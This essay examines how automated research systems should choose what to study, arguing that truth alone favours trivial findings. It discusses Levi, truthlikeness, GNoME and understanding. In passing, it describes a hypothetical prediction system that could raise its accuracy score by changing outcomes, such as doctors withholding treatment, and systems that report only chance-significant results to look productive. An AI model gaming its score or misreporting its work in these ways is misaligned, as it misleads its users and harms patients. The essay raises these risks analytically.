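# What automated research systems should aim at besides finding truths

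## How automated research systems choose what to study

An automated research system, often called an AI scientist, is an AI system that carries out several stages of research, from proposing questions to writing up results. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces these systems back to Adam, a laboratory robot of the 2000s that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes. Most newer systems add tools to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Many of them read papers, write code and analyse existing data rather than run laboratory experiments.

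An automated research system has to choose what to study because there are far more questions than anyone can test, and many true answers are of no use to anybody. Its research objective is the rule or score it uses to rank questions, hypotheses or findings.

### The research loop

Suppose a hospital gives a system a table of several thousand patients, with forty columns such as age, smoking, prescriptions, blood tests and diagnoses, and lets it run 500 tests without telling it what to look for. Real experiments have been similar. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gave a system 21 datasets, including one on brain donors across the range of Alzheimer's disease, and let it test 500 hypotheses on each. Such a system repeatedly proposes, ranks and tests hypotheses, then interprets and reports the results, and a preference about what is worth finding can influence every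 step.

In the proposing step, a language model writes hypotheses, such as "among patients over 70, those on drug A have worse kidney function". Its instructions affect which hypotheses it writes. A request for "interesting" hypotheses produces a different list from a request for ones that might change treatment. The hypotheses also depend on what information the model is given. Agarwal and colleagues gave their model the earlier results along a line of inquiry, because a model that starts afresh each time has difficulty producing varied ideas.

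The system then has to rank the candidate hypotheses, because there are too many to test. Forty columns make 780 pairs. If a third column picks out a subgroup, as age did in the example, there are 29,640 combinations, and 500 tests cover less than 2% of them. Most people would look for a research objective in this ranking, which gives each hypothesis a score and puts the highest first. The score might estimate how likely the hypothesis is to be true, how many patients it concerns, or how much a panel of doctors would want to know the answer. AutoDiscovery favours lines of inquiry where results have contradicted the language model's predictions.

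The choice of test is not quite neutral, because it favors crude analyses over careful ones if the score counts positive findings. For example, a crude analysis compares patients on drug A with everyone else. A careful one also accounts for whether doctors give the drug mainly to people whose kidneys are already failing, and the association between the drug and kidney failure may well vanish as a result.

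Interpretation seems to be where current systems are weakest. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that works for up to 12 hours on a question and a dataset supplied by a scientist. Experts checked 102 statements from three of its reports and confirmed 85.5% of those based on data analysis, but only 57.9% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. Three reports is a small sample, but one run described in the paper shows how the errors arise. While investigating why cooling protects mouse brains, Kosmos ruled out a rival chemical explanation using measurements from a single point in time, when settling the point would have taken measurements over time. Scoring a system on whether it reaches firm conclusions encourages this kind of error.

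The system's last step is to report its results. An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and produces three or four reports, which leave out nearly everything it did. This should worry the hospital, because if none of the 500 hypotheses were true, about 25 would still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a report on only those 25 would make the week's work look productive.

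### Carrying out a task and setting an agenda

A system can do excellent science while choosing almost nothing about what it studies. The standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. People picked the problem, selected the training data and decided what would count as a good answer. AlphaFold then predicted the structures, and its public database holds more than 200 million of them.

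Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, distinguishes execution-level work of this kind, which carries out an investigation already chosen, from agenda-setting, which is choosing what to investigate. According to Khosrowi, machines tend to execute well when the problem has clear boundaries, good data exist, the space of possible answers is too vast for people to search, and people have no strong hunch about where in it to look. All four conditions held for protein structures, but they have no bearing on whether the structures were worth predicting. Biologists made that judgement because they knew what they would do with the answers.

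A system that is given its question can still make small decisions about what to study. A scientist gives Kosmos its question, but Kosmos chooses up to ten tasks for itself in every cycle, and it concentrated on one family of molecules in the mouse brains without being told to. King rates autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system runs its own experiments on a question that people have set. At level 4, which is roughly the level of the hospital system, it forms subsidiary questions within a broad domain. At level 5, it identifies important problems for itself, which King finds present systems rarely do.

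King also rightly separates autonomy from merit. Letting a machine set the agenda gives it more to decide but doesn't ensure that it decides well, so a level 5 system might produce trivial work while a level 3 system makes an important discovery.

### Three meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" causes a good deal of trouble in this area, because people use it for at least three things.

The aim of science is what people want from science as a whole, such as cures, explanations, and an accurate picture of the world. Philosophers disagree about this aim, and no program contains it. Even within one field, it has to be argued for. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) argues that pure mathematics aims to build a minimal framework from which existing mathematics can be rebuilt, rather than to record everything true, which a machine could enumerate. An engineer who needs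 mathematics for a calculation wants other things from it.

A training reward is a number that developers use to score a model's answers while building it. A person or a program assigns the score, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model keeps these adjustments in every later job.

A search score leaves the model alone. It ranks candidates during one piece of work, and the operator can swap it for another the next morning. Agarwal and colleagues call their score a "reward", which invites confusion: it steers a search through hypotheses, while GPT-4o, the language model that writes them, stays exactly as it was. A research objective is normally a search score. (To make matters worse, Mitchener and colleagues use "research objective" for the question that the scientist types in.)

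Confusing a system's training, its search score and the aim of science leads to bad inferences. If the hospital system produces dull findings, it may only need a better search score, not a better-trained model. But even a well-designed search score may not undo the effects of training. If graders rewarded confident prose, the reports will probably sound confident whatever score ranks the hypotheses. A high search score also does not by itself show that science has progressed, because someone still has to argue that the score tracks the aim of science.

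### What the systems can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he did not publish an ordinary paper. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Volunteers ran it through several independent checkers and certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

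Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 372 results on open problems from most areas of mathematics, after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results took one prompt to one AI agent.

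AI research is moving in the same direction, but less evenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites figures OpenAI published in November showing that its agents independently complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

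People had already posed the problems behind all of these successes, and models are still worse at choosing problems than at solving them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations, its researchers judged none of them useful. The likely reason is that developers can easily reward a model in training when a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. They have no such check for the choice of a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes years to show. It is unclear how long the gap will last, because METR tested only one narrow kind of proposal and the length of task that models can finish has been doubling about every four months.

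### Choosing once results are cheap

Until recently, mathematicians thought hard about whether a problem deserved their time, since it could take two years, and journals received only the results of the problems they chose. Leech and colleagues' upper estimate for a successful attempt by an automated system is $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI's 4,000 attempts cost $4 million, or about $11,000 per result. On the lower estimate, each result cost about $1,100. At these prices, no one has to decide whether a problem is worth studying before attempting it.

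The number of people who can read the results has not grown as fast as the number of results. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) describes mathematicians who are excited but also alarmed, partly about what so many results will do to peer review. Gangloff concludes more generally that selection becomes the bottleneck as generation gets easier.

For now, research is often limited by the capacity to check results. Within four days of OpenAI's release, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and fourteen others had needed repairs. But in mathematics, checking, like proving, is getting easier. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, and volunteers checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in about a day. Lean cannot judge whether a theorem was worth proving.

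A system with a bigger budget still has to choose. If the hospital system can run 30,000 tests instead of 500, it can test every combination in the table, but it may return as many as 1,500 false positives mixed in with any real findings, to a doctor who has time to read ten results. The system then has to choose which results to report, rather than rank which hypotheses to test. Where tests stay expensive, as in a laboratory that has to grow cells or treat mice, the system still has to rank hypotheses before testing them. This is harder when hypotheses are easy to generate, because more of them compete for the same laboratory resources.

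Automated research systems should choose what to study by its significance, meaning whatever makes one truth more worth knowing than another, for theory or for practice. This differs from statistical significance, which concerns only how easily chance could have produced a result. It is significant that drug A damages kidneys, but not that patients admitted on Tuesdays are very slightly taller, even if that is true.

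Significance applies to findings, but before there is a finding, the relevant criterion is pursuit-worthiness, which is whether a question or hypothesis deserves investigation now, given its promise and the resources it would take. Pursuit-worthiness depends little on belief. A doctor may think drug A is probably safe and still put testing it near the top of the list, because the test is cheap and a harm would matter a great deal. Khosrowi concedes that people can rarely agree on how to measure pursuit-worthiness.

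A program still needs a measure, so developers give it a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality they care about. Citations are a proxy for importance. For theorems, some systems divide the length of the proof by the length of the statement, on the assumption that a short claim with a long proof is likely to be deep. Gangloff points out that every such proxy has obvious counterexamples when used alone. A person who glances at the number will usually notice them, but a system that searches thousands of candidates for the highest value will tend to select them, because they score high without having the quality the proxy is meant to measure.

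This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the hospital system is scored by how many associations pass the 5% threshold, the surest way to a high score is to run 500 tests on columns that are bound to be correlated, such as weight and waist size.

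## Why truth alone favours trivial findings

Truth alone doesn't work as a research objective, though it has more merit than most simple rules. It would be the simplest objective to use. Developers could score the hospital system by how many true findings it returns, or by how rarely it is wrong, and leave the doctors to pick out what they need.

### The case for truth

Truth looks like a neutral aim. The hospital's heart and kidney specialists disagree about which findings matter most, but neither group wants false ones. Developers who reward only truth don't have to take sides, and nobody can accuse them of building their own priorities into the system.

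Truth is also easier to check than other aims of research. The proof assistant Lean can certify a proof, and testing an association in a second group of patients can confirm or refute it, but no comparable procedure shows that a finding was worth having. Some philosophers, called veritists, hold that accuracy is the only basic virtue a belief can have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* notes that, on this view, any other virtue of a degree of belief must derive from its accuracy.

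The third argument is about safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version and proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories and weight each one by its prior probability, which is higher for shorter theories, multiplied by the probability that the theory gives to the observed data. An inference machine would then turn the weighted theories into probabilities for particular answers. A doctor could ask how likely drug A is to damage kidneys and get a number with an explanation, from a system that has no goal that depends on what the doctor does next.

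The safety argument is that an agent that learns from rewards can raise its reward by changing the world, whereas training would improve the Scientist AI only by adjusting its internal parameters to fit a fixed body of data. Bengio and colleagues think that aiming for accuracy can still be unsafe, because a system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might make the world more predictable. For example, a system that scored points whenever its forecasts of kidney failure came true would score more if doctors stopped treating the patients it expected to get worse. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep the training objective separate from real-world outcomes, and suggest asking the system what would happen if its answer had no influence on anything.

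This is a good argument for judging answers by whether they are true. It gives much less support for using truth to choose the questions, because the Scientist AI answers whatever its users ask and relies on them to decide what matters.

Elon Musk's company xAI has made truth its public aim. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk planned a "good AGI", an AI that can learn the tasks humans can and whose main purpose would be to understand the universe. According to Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"*, Musk suggested making such an AI safer by making it curious instead of programming it with morality. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines truth seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality".

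That definition gives little guidance as a research objective because it provides no way to rank one truth above another. SpaceX's evidence has the same gap. The company cites the score of xAI's model Grok on GPQA Diamond, a set of questions written by experts, so the score measures how well Grok answers questions, not how well it would choose them. SpaceX also says that access to posts on the social network X helps Grok seek the truth. Posts help less than this suggests, because a post shows only that someone wrote it. The Scientist AI proposal treats "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as separate statements, and the truth of a statement as only one possible cause of someone writing it.

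xAI doesn't rely on truth alone in practice either. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) gives the mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", which is already two aims. It also describes training Grok to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, however accurate the answer would be.

### Sand, telephone directories and sums

A system that aims only to find truths, no matter which, will find the easiest ones. Philosophers have argued for decades that, for this reason, inquiry must aim at something besides truth. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, collects the standard statements of this argument before criticising it. William Alston wrote that if we cared only about multiplying truths, we could not do better than memorise telephone directories. Dennis Whitcomb's example is that knowing the number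 of grains of sand on the nearest beach is worse than knowing a deep truth of physics.

Michael DePaul gave the most careful version of this argument. He compared two sets containing the same number of true beliefs. The first is a well-established scientific theory together with all the evidence for it, and the second is a collection of beliefs about simple sums and whatever happens to be passing through your mind. Most people would call the first set better, and better as knowledge, whatever its practical use. So something other than truth must account for the difference.

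Susan Haack added that truths are much easier to get if you don't mind their being trivial. This matters more for machines than for people, because a person would soon get bored of collecting trivial truths, while a program will continue for as long as its score keeps rising. Suppose the hospital's table covers 5,000 patients. Comparing the ages of every pair gives about 12.5 million true statements, such as "patient 17 is older than patient 4,203". The system could do the same with every other column of numbers, without running any statistical tests or risking any false positives.

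### Safe statements and Levi's trade-off

The hospital might instead score the system by the share of its statements that are true, rather than the number, but this would reward it for committing to as little as possible, which is the surest way to avoid errors. As William James pointed out, avoiding errors is a separate aim from gaining truths.

Karl Popper argued that the more information a statement contains, the less probable it is. "Drug A damages the kidneys of patients over 70" cannot be more probable than "drug A damages some organ in some patients", because the second is true whenever the first is. The extreme case is a tautology, a statement that logic alone makes true, such as "drug A damages the kidneys or it doesn't". It has a probability of 1 but gives the doctor no information. Popper concluded that scientists should look for bold conjectures and try hard to refute them.

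Content can't be the only goal either. A contradiction has the most content because it rules out every possibility, so a system that maximised content would contradict itself. The philosopher Isaac Levi spent much of his career on the balance between truth and content. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) traces this work back to his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*.

Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, treats the choice of an answer as a gamble with two payoffs. The first, T, is 1 if the answer h is true and 0 if it is false. The second is informational value, 1 − M(h), where M(h) runs from 0 to 1 and is high when h says little. The utility of accepting h is a weighted average of the two:

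αT + (1 − α)(1 − M(h))

Levi requires α to be at least one half, so that a false answer never scores higher than a true one, however informative it is. Dividing by α, dropping a constant and averaging over whether h is true gives the expected epistemic utility:

P(h) − qM(h), where q = (1 − α)/α

P(h) is the probability of h on the present evidence. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, describes q, which lies between 0 and 1, as the inquirer's degree of boldness. A tautology has P = 1 and M = 1, while a bold hypothesis about drug A might have P = 0.6 and M = 0.1.

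| Boldness q | Tautology | Bold hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The two scores cross at q ≈ 0.44. Accepting the bold hypothesis means rejecting its denial, which has P = 0.4 and M = 0.9. Levi's rule is to reject a possibility only when its probability is below q times its M, so here q must exceed 0.4/0.9. In the top row, where q is 0, only probability counts, and no evidence could make an informative answer score higher than the tautology. Levi rightly takes this as a reason to deny that avoiding error is the only aim of inquiry.

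Small changes in q can change the best answer in less extreme cases too. Olsson imagines a chemist predicting the colour of a liquid, where the probabilities are 0.9 for red, 0.09 for white and 0.01 for blue, and M is one third for each colour. At q = 0.3 the best answer is "red". At q = 0.2 it is "red or white", and the chemist may want to run the experiment after all.

Levi disagrees with Popper about the meaning of M. For Levi, M measures how little an answer says, while P measures how far the evidence supports it, and the two need not match. After a large trial, "drug A doubles the risk of kidney failure" can be both informative and probable, so a system that values content needn't prefer improbable answers. Levi also rejects the idea that simpler or more explanatory hypotheses are more likely to be true, which he considers more optimistic than reasoned. That objection seems to apply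 to the Scientist AI, which gives shorter theories a higher prior. Enough data will usually outweigh the prior, but where data are scarce the system would be relying on a preference for shorter theories that the aim of finding truths doesn't justify.

The formula therefore needs two settings, q and M, that no fact about drug A can supply. Someone has to choose them, so the formula lacks the neutrality that made truth attractive. M might reward simplicity or another theoretical virtue, such as explanatory power. Levi allows that it could even reward agreement with a political agenda.

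A more serious limitation is that Levi's formula is meant only for comparing answers to the same question, so it removes empty answers but does not penalise trivial questions. Suppose someone asks how many grains of sand are in a bucket, and a million answers are possible, all with equal M. After a careful count, the right answer might have P = 0.99 and M = 0.000001. It would then score 0.99 at any level of boldness, far above the hypothesis about drug A.

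### Whether trivial truths contain less truth

Treanor offers a reply for those who think truth is the only aim. Perhaps people prefer physics to facts about sand because physics contains more truth, in which case they just want more truth.

Treanor's argument starts with two statements, "Affan has a daughter" and "Affan has a daughter and a son". The second is better to know, and the obvious explanation is that it contains more truth. A sentence can also combine several truths without using the word "and". "Socrates is dead", an example from Bertrand Russell, combines the claims that Socrates was alive and that he isn't now. "Stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse due to gravity" also contains a great deal of information. Treanor says that counting sentences to measure truth is like counting swigs to measure whisky, except that swigs vary much less in size. DePaul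 compares equal numbers of beliefs but gives no reason to think that the two sets contain equal amounts of truth, so the comparison proves nothing.

Treanor successfully criticises the original argument by showing that nobody has established that trivial and important truths contain equal amounts of truth, but doesn't show that the trivial ones contain less. The paper also grants that truth may not be the only goal of inquiry.

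A developer who wanted to use Treanor's idea would need to measure amounts of truth, and the obvious measures go wrong:

- Counting what follows from a statement doesn't help, because infinitely many things follow from any statement. "Drug A damages kidneys" implies "drug A damages kidneys or the moon is cheese", and so on for every other ending.
- Counting the possibilities that a statement rules out requires someone to decide how finely to divide the possibilities, which is much the same decision as choosing Levi's M.
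- Counting bits, the standard unit of information, favours the wrong side. A directory of a million random ten-digit numbers contains about 33 million bits. The answer to whether drug A damages kidneys, yes or no, contains at most one.

A defender could reply that the one-bit answer comes with many related facts about kidneys, and that a proper measure would count them all. That may be right, but no one has a way to compute which facts to include, and until someone does, a system built to maximise truth will maximise whatever its developers can count.

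A more modest defence of truth doesn't depend on how many truths are found. Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, argues that truth can be a fundamental value even if we don't value every truth equally. This may well be right, but a research system would still need to know which truths to value more. Philip Kitcher tries to provide one such standard by tying the significance of truths to the interests of a society.

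### Closeness to the truth

Strict truth is also a flawed objective because much of the best science is false. Newton's mechanics gets some orbits slightly wrong, so it would score zero on a strict test, while "planets move" would get full marks. Philosophers have therefore tried to define truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth. If drug A raises the risk of kidney failure by 28%, an estimate of 30% is false, but it is worth far more than the true statement that the risk rises, falls or stays the same.

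Research systems need to allow for useful falsehoods. Bengio and colleagues expect that a Scientist AI with limited computing power would rely on the approximations of chemistry rather than the equations of quantum physics for large molecules. The equations are more accurate, but no computer can solve them at that scale.

Defining truthlikeness has proved hard. Popper proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, implies no falsehood that B doesn't, and either implies an extra truth or avoids one of B's falsehoods. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that on this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Suppose A implies a falsehood f and also a truth t that B doesn't imply. Then A implies "t and f", which is false. B doesn't imply this, because it doesn't imply t. So adding a truth to a false theory always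 adds a falsehood, and a similar argument shows that removing a falsehood always removes a truth. Popper accepted the criticism.

Later definitions mostly compare a theory with the facts feature by feature, which leads to a problem about language that Miller also raised. Miller's example used the weather, but it also works in a hospital. Suppose a patient's kidney, liver and heart tests are all positive, and two reports get them wrong. A colleague then records the same results differently, storing the kidney result and whether each of the other tests agrees with it.

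| | Kidney, liver, heart | Kidney, liver agrees?, heart agrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +, +, + | +, yes, yes |
| Report A | −, +, + (one error) | −, no, no (three errors) |
| Report B | −, −, − (three errors) | −, yes, yes (one error) |

Both columns contain exactly the same information. Report A is closer to the truth in the first and Report B in the second.

Most doctors would say that test results are real properties of the patient, while "agrees with the kidney test" is an artificial one. They have good reasons, such as the fact that each organ can fail separately, but those reasons come from medicine. Logic alone can't justify the distinction, because each set of columns can be defined from the other. The problem is worse for a system that invents its own variables, since no doctor has vetted them. A truthlikeness score therefore depends on an earlier decision about which distinctions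 matter, and that decision already includes part of the judgement of significance that aiming for truth was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Theorems and crystals

The clearest machine example comes from mathematics. A program can list every theorem of a formal system by generating strings of symbols in order of length, checking whether each is a valid proof, and recording what it proves. If the axioms are true, every statement on the list is true, and every theorem eventually appears. The program therefore can't be faulted if truth is the only standard.

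A program that tried every string of symbols and kept whatever theorems Lean certified would produce worthless output. Lean would certify a trillion theorems that just add two numbers below a million. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are already about 10³⁴ strings of length 20, so the program would never get near the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. People had supplied the open problems behind OpenAI's 372 results, which kept those results from being trivial. Developers who want a program to choose its own theorems have to add some measure of how interesting a theorem is.

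Materials science provides a more realistic and more disputed case. In 2023 Google DeepMind published the predictions of GNoME, an AI tool that searches for stable crystals. According to a Financial Times passage reposted by HumanProgress, GNoME predicted 2.2 million theoretically stable structures that nobody had made, more than 45 times the number of such substances previously discovered.

A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing materials has lower energy. Stability therefore depends on which competitors are considered, and the 2.2 million structures are stable relative to the Materials Project, an existing database. Aykol (2024), in slides for Google DeepMind, puts the number of new stable materials at just over 400,000. Calculation and experiment can both test whether a crystal is stable, so GNoME's target is a form of truth, but it does not include whether anyone would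 want the crystal.

The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) looked for compounds that a chemist would want and, in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, reported "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Of these three criteria, only credibility is close to what GNoME optimised. A stable crystal can still be a minor variation on a known one, or have no use.

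Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) overstate this criticism in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, where they cite it as showing that materials scientists consider GNoME's outputs largely impossible to make. The original phrase, "scant evidence", allows that the list may contain good compounds nobody has yet identified. Thais and colleagues are more justified in treating GNoME as an example of Goodhart's law, in which predicted stability was used as a proxy for scientific value.

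Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have answered the critics directly, but Aykol's slides, from six months after the criticism, contain evidence it could use in a reply. Experimenters had already made 736 of the predicted structures. This is less than 0.2% of the 400,000, but the low share isn't strong evidence against GNoME, because making crystals is slow and chemists have tried very few of them. The 736 structures are good evidence that GNoME's predictions are often true, but not that they are novel or useful, and the critics complained mostly about novelty and utility. A better answer is an experiment in which Miura and colleagues used GNoME's predicted stabilities to guide the synthesis of new chlorides containing four elements. The predictions helped chemists make something new, though this is a single case and the chemists had chosen what to make.

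Aykol also presents GNoME as a foundation for simulating materials faster and at larger scales. If that works, the trained model may be more useful than the list. A chemist who wants a better battery still has to search the 400,000 entries for a material that conducts well, costs little and isn't poisonous, and GNoME's stability score doesn't indicate any of these.

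## Explanation and understanding as goals

A better predictor than GNoME could solve the battery chemist's problem by predicting conductivity, cost and toxicity as well as stability. The chemist could then pick the best material on the list. Many scientists would still feel that something was missing, because the list wouldn't explain why that material conducts so well. On a popular view in the philosophy of science, research aims at such explanations, or at the understanding they bring, and truths are worth having when they contribute to that aim.

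### An oracle that predicts everything

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. The oracle would transform technology, but they think scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. If so, science aims at more than correct prediction.

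Thais and colleagues go further and argue that an oracle would not be doing science, any more than a calculator replaces mathematics. One of their reasons is that accurate predictions may not track the causes of a phenomenon. This is a good objection to ordinary predictors. If doctors give drug A mainly to people whose kidneys are already failing, prescriptions will predict kidney failure well, but taking those patients off the drug won't help them. The objection fails against the imagined oracle, however, because it predicts the result of every experiment, including a trial that takes patients off drug A.

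The oracle's user would lack a reason to ask about one trial rather than another. If the hospital stocks 1,000 drugs, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples to ask about, before anyone considers doses. An explanation shortens the list. A doctor who knows that drug A narrows the blood vessels supplying the kidneys will ask first about patients who are dehydrated or who take something else that reduces blood flow. Thais and colleagues similarly write that good science raises new questions as well as answering old ones. This point about choosing questions is the most useful part of the oracle argument for a system that has to choose its own.

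### What counts as understanding

Philosophers of science in the early twentieth century mostly left understanding to psychologists. In 2005 Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on feelings. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without exact calculation. A doctor who sees at once that dehydration will make a drug more dangerous meets this test, but one who has to run a computer model of blood flow for every patient does not.

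An examiner can apply the criterion of intelligibility by asking someone for a theory's consequences and checking the answers. But the result depends on who answers. A theory that a kidney specialist finds intelligible may baffle a heart surgeon, so no program could work out a theory's intelligibility from the theory alone.

An older idea, explanation as unification, looks easier to compute. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. For example, a few assumptions about moving molecules account for several gas laws that once seemed unrelated. Counting facts has the same problem as counting truths, because "and" can join two facts into one. Philip Kitcher therefore counted patterns of argument. On his account, the best explanations derive the most conclusions from the fewest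 patterns, provided the patterns restrict which arguments fit them. Without that condition, "it happened because God wanted it" would explain everything with a single pattern.

Unification explains well why the number of grains on a beach is trivial: knowing it doesn't help explain any other fact. Unification also resembles data compression, which some researchers have used as a reward for machines. But a finding can explain a lot to the people who need it while unifying almost nothing. Drug A might damage kidneys by a mechanism that no other drug shares, and the hospital would still want to know the mechanism.

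### Whether realists should aim at theoretical virtues

Unification is one of the theoretical virtues, the qualities that scientists value in a theory. Others are accuracy, consistency, simplicity, broad scope and fruitfulness in suggesting further research. Mohammadian (2025), in *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing*, argues that theorists should aim for the best balance of these virtues, and that even scientific realists, who think science aims at true theories, should agree.

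The argument starts with a realist who believes a theory's claims about electrons only once instruments can detect the properties it describes. Building those instruments requires a good enough theory. Mohammadian's example is the scanning electron microscope, which makes images by sweeping a beam of electrons across a sample. Its designers needed a theory that was consistent, accurate to the nanometre, broad enough to cover both the beam and the sample, and able to predict which signals would come back. The theory also had to fit the theories behind the other components. If it had lacked these virtues, the designers could not have built the microscope, and the realist would have had less reason to believe the theory. So anyone who wants true theories must also want theories with these virtues.

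This works for the virtues the microscope needed, but simplicity and unification aren't among them. For these two, Mohammadian relies on realists who hold that simpler and more unified theories are more likely to be true, which Levi denied.

Mohammadian also argues that the virtues, unlike truth alone, can be used to identify which truths are significant. On this view, a problem is significant if solving it would lead to more accurate, unified or fruitful theories. A system could use this as its research objective, but someone would have to weight the virtues. Dark matter, for instance, helps cosmologists fit their data but looks like something added to rescue the theory. Thomas Kuhn argued that no algorithm settles such trade-offs, so a developer who writes a weighted sum is making a choice that scientists have not agreed on. A system with this objective would also neglect much of medicine,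 since showing that drug A harms patients could save lives while adding very little to any theory.

### Useful falsehoods

Physicists assume frictionless planes, economists assume perfectly rational people, and biologists treat populations as infinite. Potochnik argues in *The Diverse Aims of Science* that these idealisations contribute directly to understanding, and are not just stopgaps, because they remove details that would hide a pattern. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. The van der Waals equation includes both and is more accurate, yet the ideal gas law remains central, and for many projects the corrections would only be a hindrance.

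If Potochnik is right, truth is neither sufficient nor necessary for scientific success. An accurate count of grains of sand doesn't improve anyone's understanding. The ideal gas law helps us understand gases a great deal better, even though it is false of every real gas.

A useful claim can be false only within limits. Catherine Elgin, whose work Potochnik builds on, requires it to be "true enough", meaning that its errors are negligible for the job it does. Potochnik adds that which errors are negligible depends on the researcher's purpose. A biologist studying natural selection can treat a fairly small population as infinite, but one studying genetic drift (the random changes that come from small numbers) can't, because the assumption removes drift.

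Stephen Grimm holds that objective understanding requires truth, since the mind of someone who understands reflects reality. Grimm seems to be right about what people understand, and Potochnik about the tools they use. No biologist believes that the population is infinite, but biologists can learn from the model that selection makes a useful gene more common, which is true. If selection did nothing, the same model would produce only a feeling of insight, which Potochnik agrees is not enough. De Regt is more permissive. According to the notes for his interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, his kind of understanding doesn't depend on things being true. Understanding of that kind would be a risky objective for a language model, which can write a neat but false story about drug A in seconds. A safer rule would let the system use false assumptions if it states them openly, but require its conclusions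 about what depends on what to be true.

*Explainable AI* (2026) recommends accepting some loss of accuracy in exchange for simple, general mechanisms. Its example, that Kepler's elliptical orbits were less accurate than Ptolemy's system, is wrong, because Kepler's orbits fitted the planets better. The ideal gas law would have been a better example. The paper also recommends symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. But a short formula can still explain nothing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes a formula that the physicist Kyle Cranmer and collaborators obtained with symbolic regression for the density of clumps of dark matter. It fits better than the formula people had devised, but Cranmer says "it's lacking the story about how you get there".

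### Theseus

Krenn, a physicist, had the same trouble with programs that design experiments in quantum optics. The early ones combined optical parts by brute force. A useful design took tens of thousands of hours of processor time, and physicists then needed weeks or months to work out why it worked. Around 2019, Krenn's group tried to speed up that analysis and realised that they couldn't say what understanding was. They found de Regt's criterion and built an algorithm, Theseus, around it. Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020) describe Theseus in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*.

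Theseus represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a path that a photon (a particle of light) can take. A line between two points stands for a pair of photons that a source may emit into those paths. The line's colours show a property of the photons, such as polarisation, and its weight ω shows how strongly that pair contributes. One graph can stand for several arrangements of equipment, so using graphs removes most of the unnecessary detail before the search begins.

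The search starts with every possible line and adjusts the weights to minimise

L(ω) = (1 − F(ω)) + α|ω|₁

F is the fidelity, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the experiment's output is to the quantum state the physicists want. The second term adds up the sizes of the weights, so it pushes the weights of unnecessary lines towards zero. Once F passes 0.95 and the weights are small enough, Theseus deletes a line and optimises again. It repeats this until it can no longer find a working graph with fewer lines.

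One target was a state of six photons in which each photon takes one of three values and all six always agree. Earlier work had proved that this kind of equipment can't produce the state perfectly, because an unwanted combination always appears. Theseus started from a graph with 135 lines and found one that gives each of the three wanted combinations a strength of ω and the unwanted one a strength of only ω³. Probabilities go with the square of the strength, so if ω is 0.1, the unwanted combination turns up 10,000 times less often than each wanted one. The drawback is far fewer usable detections overall. The physicists saw how the graph worked and extended the idea to more photons and more values without running the program again, which is almost exactly what de Regt and Dieks ask for.

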